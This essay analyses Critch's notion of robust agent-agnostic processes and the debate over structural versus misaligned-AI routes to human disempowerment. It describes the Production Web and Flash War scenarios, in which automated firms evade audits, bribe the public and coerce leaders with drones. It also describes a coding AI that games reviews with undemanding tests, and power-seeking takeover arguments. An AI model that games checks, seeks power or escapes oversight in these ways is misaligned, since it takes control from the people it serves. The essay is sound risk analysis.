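# Robust agent-agnostic processes: structure, selection and misaligned AI in accounts of human disempowerment

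## Structural and agent-centred accounts of losing power to AI

A robust agent-agnostic process is a process among several agents that tends towards the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. An agent here is anything that acts in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company, a government or an AI system. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) introduced the term in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and argued that such processes could drive humanity to extinction without any one AI system or company being the cause. The idea falls between two older explanations of how people might lose power to AI. An agent-centred account explains the loss by what particular agents, usually AI systems with the wrong aims, are trying to do. A structural account explains it by the rules, relations and incentives among agents, which can lead to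 an outcome none of them wants.

On either account, people would lose their say over what happens to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls humans disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and distinguishes two degrees. In relative disempowerment, people keep plenty of money, perhaps from dividends or a basic income, while AI systems take over a growing share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems have outcompeted them for land and energy.

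### AI systems with the wrong aims

The usual test for wrong aims comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he gave this property its more exact name, intent alignment, and called a system misaligned if it is not trying to do what people want.

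Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment depends on what a system is trying to do. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks its owner likes them, when the owner prefers oranges, still counts as aligned. A better-informed assistant would be more useful but no more aligned. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) also separates misalignment from incompetence. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has a competence problem. Misaligned behaviour is closer to an employee stealing from the company, or a heat-seeking missile chasing the wrong target. In these cases the system performs well at something its designers did not intend. Christiano admits that the 2018 definition is "extremely imprecise", since neither "trying" nor "what the operator wants" has a clear meaning for a machine.

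Training can give an AI system the wrong aims. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's strategy, describes an AI system that writes software. Human programmers review its code, and training rewards the system according to how many of its proposed changes go into use. The developers want good code, but because the reward depends on acceptance, the system can learn to aim at that instead, for example by writing undemanding tests that its code will pass.

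A misaligned system, such as one that games its code reviews, threatens anyone's hold on the future only if it also seeks power. Carlsmith expects such systems to seek power because money, computing capacity and not being switched off are useful for nearly any goal. A system that plans well and understands its situation will therefore tend to have a reason to secure them, whatever its final goal. This hypothesis is called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players learned hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The reward depended only on seeing or staying unseen, yet the players learned to take control of the objects, and the hiders learned to lock ramps away from the seekers. This is weak evidence about the wider world, because the environment was very simple and its designers had done nothing to discourage taking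 objects. A misaligned system also need not seek power. Carlsmith's counterexample is a grid controller that wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms, which harms the other town but doesn't endanger humanity.

The full argument runs to catastrophe in six steps, each conditional on the ones before. By 2070:

1. it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it;
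2. there are strong incentives to build and deploy them;
3. versions that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway;
4. some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage between them;
5. this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power;
6. that loss is an existential catastrophe.

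Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and above 10 per cent a year later. Much of this agent-centred argument is already about incentives. The second step is entirely about them, and the third depends partly on what people will find attractive to deploy.

### Outcomes that nobody wants

An arms race is a familiar example of a bad outcome that nobody wants. Two governments each decide whether to build a new weapon without knowing what the other will do. Each scores the possible outcomes the same way: 3 if neither builds, 2 if it builds alone, 1 if both build, and 0 if only its rival builds. If a government thinks its rival will build with probability *p*, the expected score is 2 − *p* for building and 3 − 3*p* for holding back, so building is better when *p* is greater than one half. Two governments that would both prefer no weapons will therefore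 both build if each thinks the other is slightly more likely than not to build, and each will then see its suspicion confirmed.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) set out the idea of structural risk from AI. It quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, as saying that the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it found itself at a disadvantage. Analysts at the time mostly sorted risks from AI into two kinds. In misuse, someone uses AI to do harm, for example by forging a video to disrupt an election. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings and crashing.

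Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories draw attention to the last step in the causal chain, the person who misuses a technology or the machine that fails. Structural risk arises earlier, from how a technology shapes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation shapes the technology. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Mobilisation schedules interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped to turn defensive fears into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but any contribution they made came while they were working as designed and nobody was misusing them.

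Under the misuse perspective, one imagines a different user, and under the accident perspective, a more careful engineer. The structural claim is that in many situations changing one agent's behaviour would barely affect the level of risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than what set off the slide. Shah and colleagues, with Dafoe among the co-authors, later built this idea into a definition. They define structural risks as harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems that no change to one person's conduct, or to one system's alignment or safeguards, would have prevented. Changing all of the agents together could still prevent such a harm.

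Structural explanations often describe a situation as multipolar, meaning that several AI systems, or several powers equipped with AI, compete and none dominates. An example is five companies selling rival systems of similar strength. Critch contrasts this with a unipolar situation, in which there is just one superpower. An account can be multipolar without being structural. Carlsmith, for example, adds up the power-seeking of many misaligned systems, and his argument does not depend on a single winner.

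Selection pressure is the tendency of some variants to spread because they survive, grow or multiply more than others. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, observe that it acts on AI systems both during training and afterwards, when developers, customers and regulators decide which models to use, copy or ban. If customers keep dropping assistants that stop to ask permission, then after a few product generations most assistants won't ask, even though nobody decided that they shouldn't. Hammond and colleagues distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can affect rivals that cannot adapt.

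A bargaining failure is an outcome that every party likes less than some agreement they could have made. It can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a seller values a car at 5,000 dollars and can name one price, knowing only that the buyer is equally likely to value it at 6,000 or at 10,000. Asking 6,000 brings a sure gain of 1,000. Asking 10,000 brings a gain of 5,000 half the time, or 2,500 on average. The seller therefore asks for 10,000, and half the time loses a buyer who would have paid 5,500. Hammond and colleagues trace some avoidable wars to the same trade-off between a better deal and the risk of refusal, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and objectives.

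### Why the two accounts seem to compete

Critch gives two explanations for the same imagined end of humanity. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents each played a significant part, though none was primarily responsible. Its natural remedy is to ensure that all of these agents strongly prefer not to push humans aside. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to produce gradually excluded humans from control, and its natural remedy is to reduce that pressure and introduce more cooperative ways of interacting.

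The two accounts also differ on who is to blame. If an AI system seizes power because of its aims, the obvious people to question are those who trained it, but if people lose power through competition, there may be nobody to question. According to Hammond and colleagues, a similar problem arises in law because liability often depends on someone having failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user intended a harm or should have expected it, neither may be liable.

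Researchers split the same way over what to work on. Shah and colleagues limit Google DeepMind's technical plan to misuse and misalignment. They exclude structural risks because these often call for new norms or institutions and are unlikely to have a single technical solution, though they say better alignment techniques would make solutions easier to carry out. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that Critch wants the field to focus on cases with many AI systems and many people. Carlsmith disagrees, and would feel "substantially better" about the situation if the case of one system and one user were solved. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power by small steps without any coordinated power-seeking, and that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

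These positions are less opposed than they sound, because a measure can remove most of a danger and still not be sufficient. The dispute is over how much danger would remain if every AI system did its best for its own user. Cause and speed are also separate questions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, contrasts gradual disempowerment with the sudden takeovers of conventional accounts. But misaligned systems could gather power slowly, and a crisis between two armed and frightened states can peak within days.

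Critch regards the agent-focused and agent-agnostic views as complementary, like chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, presents structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018 is the usual example of technical and structural causes overlapping. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the collision, but engineers had turned the system off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when the new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more or better engineers might have helped, but insist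 that the career and market pressures also raised the risk.

Saying that both mattered is cheap, though. One can say it of almost any disaster, and it leaves open what different engineers would have done under the same pressure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also contains a footnote describing Critch's notion as essentially the same idea as the structural perspective. If that is right, the notion restates one of the two accounts and joins nothing. To count as a real combination it has to meet three requirements:

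1. Its users can state what structure contributes: which rules, incentives or gaps in information push towards the outcome, and by what route.
2. They can state what the agents' aims contribute, including the aims of AI systems. If the answer is "nothing", the notion is simply a structural account.
3. They can derive a prediction from it that neither account yields alone.

The arms race illustrates the third requirement on a small scale. The scores in that example represented the governments' aims, and with those scores a government would build the weapon once it put the chance of its rival building above one half. Suppose a new government minds being caught without the weapon slightly less, and scores that outcome at half a point instead of zero. It will hold back until the chance of its rival building passes two in three. The chance it assigns depends on structure, such as whether inspectors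 can count the other side's weapons. At 60 per cent the new government refrains where the old one would have built, while at 80 per cent it builds as the old one would have. Nobody could work out which case applied from the aims alone or from the inspection regime alone.

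## What a robust agent-agnostic process is, and the stories Critch tells about it

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch illustrates a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. The walk is robust because it carries on towards the same end after a disturbance. The walkers also change places, with whoever is in front taking more responsibility for the route and whoever is behind mostly following. The walk is agent-agnostic because it matters little who is leading at a given moment.

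A process can be robust without being agent-agnostic, or agent-agnostic without being robust. A stubborn founder may bring a company back to the same plan after every setback, which makes its course robust, but a different founder would have had a different plan. A chain letter is agent-agnostic because any willing person can pass it on, but if each recipient forwards it to just one other, it ends with the first person who throws it away.

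Critch's definition is stronger in some places than in others. The opening describes processes that play out "irrespective of which agents execute which steps", while the conclusion calls them "not particularly sensitive" to this, and the walkers' roles are only "somewhat agnostic". A single counterexample would refute the strong version, while the weaker ones allow some exceptions but need a measure of how much sensitivity is too much.

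In the walk example, it may be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere than by persuading that person to leave the group. Critch suspects that some routes to human extinction are similar. Aligning or shutting down one AI system or one company would not block them, and might be harder than changing the structure around it. Critch therefore treats preventing harmful RAAPs as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people pursuing their own ends produce a chosen result. For example, if the winner of an auction pays only the second-highest bid, all the bidders have a reason to bid what the object is worth to them.

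### What keeps a process on course

A robust process probably has a control loop, meaning feedback that pushes it back after a disturbance. A thermostat is a standard example. On the walk to the restaurant, the straggler notices the gap and speeds up. Critch argues that competition provides this feedback in an economy, because faster ways of producing things spread and slower ones disappear, including those that rely on human labour. Someone who has identified such a loop can predict, without knowing which jobs will go first, that automated systems will replace people. They may also find the loop a better place to intervene than any one company.

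Unlike a thermostat, a market doesn't measure anything against a target. It only rewards firms that do better than their rivals, so it corrects some disturbances and not others. If one company slows down, it loses customers, but if a law slows all companies equally, none gains an advantage and nothing pushes the industry back to its old speed.

Critch finds a different kind of loop in tightly coupled systems, where a failure in one part spreads quickly to the rest. Engineers often patch the problems of tight coupling by adding more of it, so the process of building such systems reinforces itself.

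RAAPs can also be beneficial. Critch endorses a proposal for market-like competition among regulators of AI because it could become a self-sustaining process that protects society. Critch also admires high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. The usual example is the flight deck of an aircraft carrier, where the procedures persist even though the crew constantly changes.

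It is tempting to describe a process like this as if it wanted something. Critch declines to treat RAAPs as agents, on the grounds that this would cause more confusion than it is worth, but offers an informal definition to readers who prefer to. Take an agent *A* and a set of host agents *A*₁ to *A*ₙ. *A* is a RAAP running on those hosts if it meets two conditions:

1. the boundary between *A* and its surroundings cuts across the boundaries of the hosts;
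2. *A* tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with it at the level of one host.

A company fits this optional definition. It includes its employees' decisions at work but not their private lives, and it usually survives a resignation. But the definition is looser than the main one, because a company that loses its chief engineer and switches from making cars to making bicycles has kept functioning but changed course. The definition also covers interference with only one host at a time.

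Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch credits with input on the concept, explained it differently in a comment on the post under the name tkgilbert. He used "agent-agnostic" for settings where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. On this reading, one should look at whether a market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators before looking at what a given firm may do. In a second comment, he called particular forms of market failure the most likely route to multipolar failure and suggested that they might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

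Gilbert's version is easier to satisfy than Critch's, because roles can be the better explanation of an outcome even if replacing one firm would have changed it somewhat. Gilbert also speaks of "path-dependent behaviors". These can be reconciled with a process that reaches the same end by any path if history determines the structure and the structure then determines the outcome. For instance, an early accident may determine whether an industry ends up with one firm or ten, while prices afterwards depend mostly on the number of firms.

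### The Production Web

Critch's main story, the Production Web, begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which study a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find they can let the software direct their staff and even settle staff disputes. Companies that hold back from automating fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.

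The most automated companies negotiate faster and handle more deals at once, and they begin to trade mainly with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, electricity and somewhere to work. Together they can supply everything they need, forming a self-contained network called the production web. One member then develops an engineering assistant, which can also improve the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, who left with generous retirement packages.

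Up to this point most people have gained. But "maximizing production" only loosely describes the companies' objectives, which are encoded in large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business early in the boom. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail needed for an audit. The courts don't help either, because competition law judges companies largely by what they do for consumers, and these companies sell many goods at very low prices.

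Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone is certain, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits humans. Eventually they use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

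Critch later retold the story with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell 2023), which classifies risks from AI by who is accountable for them. Their version has four steps. First, AI spreads while it is helping its users. Second, competition gradually moves control from people to machines. Third, people fail to agree on when to slow this down or stop it. Fourth, once the web of companies is closed, they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. Two pressures drive the second step. Companies automate to act faster, and they prefer partners that have also automated. A company with human negotiators therefore becomes less efficient relative to its rivals and loses some of its potential trading partners.

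The 2023 version has a less definite ending. Humanity has to decide when and how to shut the web down by force, and even the best case brings decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. The worst cases are a war against the companies, or extinction before anyone mounts a coordinated defence. If the ending can vary this much, the loss of control is the robust part of the process, and extinction is one of several possible outcomes.

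The 2021 post has four versions of the story. The last involves decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on software and carry out their contracts automatically.

| | 1a: managers first | 1b: engineers first | 1c: banks adapt | 1d: autonomous organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that software takes over first | Management | Software engineering | Management | Brokering deals between companies |
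| Money | Companies drop banks for digital currencies | Same as 1a | Banks automate to keep up | A new digital currency from the first day |
| Governments | Lose the paper trail | Same as 1a | Demand detailed reports, then relax rules to attract companies | Move slowly because the changes look beneficial |
| Pace | Years | Years | Years | Factories that build factories by the start of the second year |
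| The software's objectives | Opaque parameters tuned for productive business | Same | Same | Same |
| Ending | People cannot stop the companies, and vital resources run out | Same | Same | Same |

Versions 1a and 1b differ mainly in the order of events. In 1b, a coding assistant comes first and a member of the web later builds the management software. This supports the modest point that it need not matter which profession is automated first if both eventually are. The objectives row stays the same throughout, which is one reason critics asked whether the stories are simply about misaligned AI.

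Version 1c is more informative because governments try to resist the process. They require regular reports on what the companies spend and how their objectives will benefit society. Some countries then adopt looser rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose significance. When people later ask for a shutdown, governments see no way to achieve one without civil war. In this version, regulation pushes the process off course, and competition between countries, which the story adds to competition between companies, pushes it back. That competition would not undo a rule that bound companies in every country.

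In version 1d, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a currency, GasCoin, and free software for automated bargaining. There are five autonomous organisations by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. In the second year, three of these organisations start covering the Earth with factories, each of which produces five more per day. If materials didn't run out, one factory would become more than 60 million (6¹⁰) in ten days. Critch thinks such factories are more likely in a world with several competing powers than in a world with one, because competition favours organisations that produce quickly.

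Story 1d differs in more than pace, though. Some of the organisations run anonymous news sites and release information in ways that make companies more willing to deal with them. Homeowners receive free cars and yachts to discourage them from calling for regulation. When an organisation negotiates nuclear disarmament, lethal drones visit some of the leaders "to encourage their compliance". These are the schemes of particular agents, and an agent-centred account would explain them at least as well as market pressure does.

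The flash crash of 2010 is a small real precedent for the speed. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell cite it as harm without a responsible party. The crash did not depend on anyone intending it, but it was not robust, because people then stepped in and reversed the damage.

### Flash War

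In Critch's other story, two countries each develop AI to monitor foreign weapons, hoping to deter the other from attacking. Critch gives two versions, one in which people help decide whether to retaliate and one in which they don't.

| | Flash War 1a: humans out of the loop | Flash War 1b: humans in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who retaliates | The detection system, automatically | Human delegates with public orders to retaliate |
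| What goes wrong | Country A's system malfunctions | Country A's system malfunctions and misinforms one of the teams |
| Relations between the countries | Each threatens the other with annihilation | Same |
| Ending | A war that kills everyone | Same |

In both versions, the process is the deterrence of major threats with major threats. Critch accepts that one could also call the war an accident, and that a more reliable detector would make it less likely. Both labels can apply, because the detector raises the false alarm and the distrust between the countries, with no agreed way to de-escalate, turns it into a catastrophe. A slower war would give peacemakers more time, but Critch imagines one that still ends in extinction, in which both sides reluctantly keep building robots that kill each other's citizens.

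The humans in the loop in Flash War 1b believe the alarm and follow their orders, but not everyone does. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of AI dangers, describes Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer warning of incoming American missiles to be false and chose to ignore it. His case shows that two people in the same post can respond differently to the same signal. It doesn't prove that he prevented a war, because nobody knows whether his superiors would have launched if he had passed the warning on.

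Other evidence in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) supports Critch. Operators with only seconds to check a target a computer has suggested tend to trust the machine, so keeping a human in the loop may make little difference. But the survey also describes simulated military planning in which AI models recommended more aggressive action than human strategists, up to the use of nuclear weapons. If real planning went the same way, replacing people with machines would change the odds of war even under identical threats.

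A government that relies on deterrence may not want an officer like Petrov. Its threat works better if the enemy expects automatic retaliation, which is presumably why the delegates' orders in Flash War 1b are public. It therefore has a motive to appoint obedient officers or to automate the post. In that case the structure would influence who fills the role, and the outcome might be stable because sceptical officers rarely got the job. That would be a better argument for a robust process than two parallel stories, but one would have to check whether appointments are made this way.

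### Two explanations and two kinds of remedy

Critch likens agent-focused and agent-agnostic explanations to chemistry and biology. Both explain the Production Web, and they are compatible as descriptions. A biologist who says that the heart pumps blood is not disputing the chemistry of muscle, and competition between companies likewise consists of things that companies and their customers do. For the same reason, one can't divide the blame between the two levels into shares that add up to 100 per cent.

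Critch calls the matching remedies, agents that don't want to push humans aside and gentler competition, "valuable, complementary, and arguably necessary", but concedes that gentler competition needs more work. Nobody has established what level of competition is tolerable in a given industry, or what stakeholders would have to see before accepting that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one.

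Even if two descriptions are compatible, the remedies they suggest may not both be necessary. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if nobody does anything, 8 per cent with well-aligned AI alone, 10 per cent with gentler competition alone, and 5 per cent with both. Each remedy helps, but alignment lowers the risk by 12 percentage points by itself and by only 5 once competition has eased, so the remedies partly replace each other. Both would be necessary only if a 5 per cent risk were acceptable and an 8 per cent risk were not. The dispute over Critch's stories is largely about figures like these, which the analogy with chemistry can't provide.

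### Which agents count as "whichever agents"

One can test whether a process is agent-agnostic by replacing the agent in some role with one that has different aims or abilities, and seeing whether the outcome changes. The restaurant example only changes the order of the walkers, who are the same people throughout and all want to eat. If one of them were really on the way home, that person would drop out instead of hurrying to rejoin, and might lead the others down the wrong street when in front. So the outcome depends on which friends are in the group, even though it doesn't depend on the order they walk in.

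"Whichever agents" therefore has to mean "whichever agents within some range", and Critch's post does not give the range. A complete claim would include a list of roles and, for each role *i*, a set *F*ᵢ of agents that might fill it. The claim would then be that the probability of the outcome stays above some level, say 90 per cent, for every choice of one agent from each set.

The claim is false if the sets are too wide. Some imaginable companies have owners who would never automate management, and an economy made up entirely of these companies would not produce the Production Web. If the sets contain only companies that automate whenever a rival does, the claim is true but nearly empty, because the choice of companies guarantees the result. An informative claim uses sets between these extremes. It might say, for example, that the outcome is the same even if half of all owners would give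 up a tenth of their profits to keep human managers, which someone could investigate and find false.

Robustness also depends on how many agents change at once. An owner who insists on human managers while nine competitors automate may lose business to them. If all ten insist, none of them has a cheaper rival. A process can therefore be robust to replacing any one agent but not to replacing several together. Critch's advice to persuade the whole group of walkers relies on this difference.

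Economists have run substitution tests on real market rules. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. They measured allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. Suppose two buyers value an item at 10 and 6, and two sellers can supply one each at a cost of 4 and 8. The best result is a single trade between the first buyer and the first seller, for a gain of 6. If the first buyer instead trades with the second seller, and the second buyer with the first seller, each pair gains 2, and efficiency is 4 out of 6, or 67 per cent.

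The random programs came close to 100 per cent efficiency, provided that they could not buy above their own valuation or sell below their own cost. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the auction's structure, not from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. The economist Gary Becker had drawn a similar conclusion before such simulations existed. According to Ladley, Becker found that some features of market behaviour appeared even without individual rationality, and inferred that the market mechanism produced them.

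This is much closer to a demonstration of agent-agnosticism than the Production Web is, because it has a stated range. The traders may be clever or random so long as they never trade at a loss. Other researchers could therefore test its limits. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* drops the assumption that traders can keep drawing fresh random prices. Banning loss-making trades is then no longer enough to make the continuous double auction efficient. Learning, which slightly lowered efficiency under the old assumption, now raises it sharply. The paper concludes that market rules matter, and in this case changing one rule made traders' abilities much more important to efficiency.

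Robustness also depends on which outcome is considered. Sunder's later paper, *Importance of Being Intelligent* (2022), reports that some important market outcomes are robust to traders' intelligence and others are sensitive to it. Similarly, rising production and the loss of human control are separate outcomes of the Production Web, so testing whether one is robust would not show whether the other is.

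Another weakness of Critch's variants as evidence is that Critch, who claims the outcome is robust, also chose what to vary and wrote the endings. Version 1b is an edited copy of 1a, with the deletions and additions marked. An author can write any number of such versions and give them all the same ending.

In a related debate in biology and philosophy, the population biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that scientists should trust a result more if several models with different simplifications all lead to it. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, contrasts this with the reply of Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober that the idea lacked a proper definition and that agreement among models guarantees little unless one of them is true. According to Harris, philosophers still disagree about whether such agreement can confirm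 anything.

Even on Levins's view, the Production Web stories would be weak evidence, since they are not independent. They share an author, background assumptions and much of their text, so a critic who doubts one has the same reason to doubt the rest. A better test would let sceptics choose the role-fillers and leave the ending open until the consequences had been worked out. None of this shows that Critch is wrong. The stories help readers picture a possible mechanism. Critch suggests that readers who can picture the stories probably find the market forces behind them realistic, but how realistic those forces are depends on how companies behave.

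### Do companies always take the efficient option?

LessWrong, the web forum that carried Critch's post, later invited reviews of its posts from 2021. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* credits Adam Shimi with a glowing review of Critch's post. Shimi called the post one of the most important ever written on scenarios of AI catastrophe, because it shows that no agent has to take over the world, but found some of its assumptions unconvincing. When another reader asked which ones, Shimi replied that nearly all the stories assume that a large part of the economy can and does make the most efficient change available. In the stories, managers hand over their jobs as soon as software can do them, and automated services replace banks as soon as banks are too slow. In reality, large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to the change.

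One reply is that the process only requires some companies to automate and business to move towards them. Companies don't have to find the best option, and most don't have to change their minds. Critch and Russell's version of the story adds some companies that cling to the idea that human workers must remain integral. These companies "quickly fall behind" because they can't match the prices of fully automated competitors.

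That answers the objection that the story requires everyone to be efficient, but "quickly" is still an assumption. A company with a monopoly, a protected market or loyal customers might take decades to fall behind, and governments could act in that time. Customers who prefer to deal with people might also pay enough extra to keep some human managers in business indefinitely. Policy research mentioned in Critch's own reading list gives some support to this doubt. It found that industries have sometimes raced to the top or the middle on safety, and that competition is likely to work differently from one industry to another.

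In their comparison with fossil fuels, Critch and Russell argue that people built the oil industry and now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulators. This makes it more believable that an automated industry could entrench itself. But companies that use political influence to protect themselves don't survive on efficiency alone, and owners who wanted to keep human managers could also lobby for protection.

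Shimi expected more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors. Part of that work would be to specify where the scenarios apply, which they don't yet do. The Production Web is most plausible for companies that sell similar goods, face rivals who can expand quickly, and have owners or lenders who won't tolerate falling profits. Much of manufacturing and logistics may fit that description. Hospitals, schools, family firms and regulated utilities fit it less well, and utilities are among the industries the web needs to become a closed loop.

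## Whether the Production Web requires misaligned AI

The main objection to the Production Web is that its AI systems fail their own owners. Critch published the Production Web stories on 31 March 2021 as examples of a disaster with no single culprit. In the comments, several alignment researchers replied that intent alignment would prevent almost all of it. If they are right, the stories describe ordinary misaligned AI with a larger number of systems.

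Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, wrote that the management assistants and autonomous organisations don't pursue the goals of the people who own or use them. Kosoy accepted that having many AI systems could create two further technical problems, but didn't think the stories highlighted either. Two systems that each do what their user wants might still ruin something both users need, such as a fishery. Aligned systems might also have to compete with misaligned ones already in use, and would then need to be at least as capable.

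Critch asked whether Kosoy judged the systems misaligned because of the bad ending or because of a particular decision that one of them made. The question is fair, because treating every catastrophe as proof of misaligned AI rules out structural catastrophes by definition. Critch offered to explain how a well-aligned system could have made any decision the critics picked.

The wording of the stories supports the critics, though, because the stories as written do contain misaligned AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the companies' "true objectives" are whatever their early training left in them, and people eventually realise that these objectives are "misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being and existence". Christiano took the remark about true objectives as a direct statement that the companies are misaligned. Critch would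 have said "imperfectly aligned" but accepted "misaligned". The interesting question is whether one could rewrite the stories without misaligned AI.

### What an aligned company would do

Christiano first considered a company whose AI systems are all trying to benefit its shareholders. The company would still automate, trade with other automated companies and reinvest most of its income, because that is how it makes money. But it could also pay a dividend, or ask the shareholders what to do with everything it had built. Competition explains why such a company produces so much, but not why its owners stop receiving any of it.

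People already trade and compete, and those who produce more gain influence, yet Christiano thinks most of what they make ends up as things somebody wants. He asked why this should change when aligned machines replace them. One possible answer is that some system in the web pursues production for its own sake. That would be an alignment failure, because whoever handed it the work wanted production as a means to something else. Another possible answer is that the web as a whole behaves as if it had a goal that none of its parts has, but the stories don't describe how that would happen.

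Critch replied that human economies are already on a slippery slope. He said that many people feel used by their employers in ways unrelated to their own values, and that only a minority have enough choice of jobs to avoid it. Christiano called this an important complaint about who gains from the economy, but couldn't see how it showed companies failing their shareholders.

Another commenter doubted that companies try to benefit shareholders even today, since a higher share price can leave shareholders worse off. Suppose someone owns 100 dollars of shares in each of two rivals, and one drives the other out of business, raising its own value by a tenth. The owner's 200 dollars become 110. The commenter added that a company can also raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live. An AI system instructed to maximise the share price would do these things while following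 its instructions. This gives Critch a way for owners to lose without any AI system disobeying, but the outcome then depends on whose wishes the system serves, since a system trying to do what the shareholders wanted would not poison them.

Christiano next asked about the board, whose members in the story can't tell whether their company is serving people or merely appeasing them. An aligned AI chief executive, he argued, would understand the business better than they do and could explain it to them. It would also have good reason to, since the company's owners face disaster and human cooperation might help avert it. Christiano allowed that the aligned systems might not see the danger either, but said the story would then have to explain why.

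He also asked why the companies in the story go on building factories and supplying electricity while farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out. Their systems can evidently secure scarce resources. If those systems were aligned with people, they would respond to a shortage of food at least as readily as to a shortage of electricity.

### The automated chief executive

Critch answered with a more detailed story about an automated chief executive. At first it meets its board regularly for "alignment check-ins", where the members correct decisions that depart from what they want. But the meetings slow the company down while its rivals get faster, so the board tells the chief executive to do more and more without checking in. It may warn the board that its decisions will match the members' wishes less closely, but they reply with something like "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect". Every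 board wishes the others would stop, but none manages to arrange it. Critch mentions antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one reason.

An invented example shows how sensible boards could reach this outcome. Two rival companies can each keep the check-ins or drop them. A board scores the result 3 if both keep them, 2 if both drop them, 4 if only its own company drops them and 0 if only its rival does. Dropping them scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps them, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival drops them. Both boards therefore drop them and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. In the arms race described earlier, two governments that trusted each other would have held back. Trust isn't enough for these boards, because each does better by dropping its check-ins even when it is certain that its rival will keep them. To get 3, they need an enforceable agreement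 to keep the check-ins.

This adds to the Production Web by explaining who gives up control and why, and the first steps don't require a disobedient machine. It is weaker on the question about food. Critch answered that the machines' alignment with human values has gradually declined by then, because companies easily agree on simple objectives, such as producing more, but fail to agree on complicated ones, such as protecting what people value. Critch therefore concedes that badly misaligned machines are running things by the end, but disputes how they became misaligned.

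### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought part of the disagreement came from Christiano's use of "aligned" as a yes-or-no label. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding numbers close to 1 up to 1. For example, 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, whereas 1 to the millionth power is 1.

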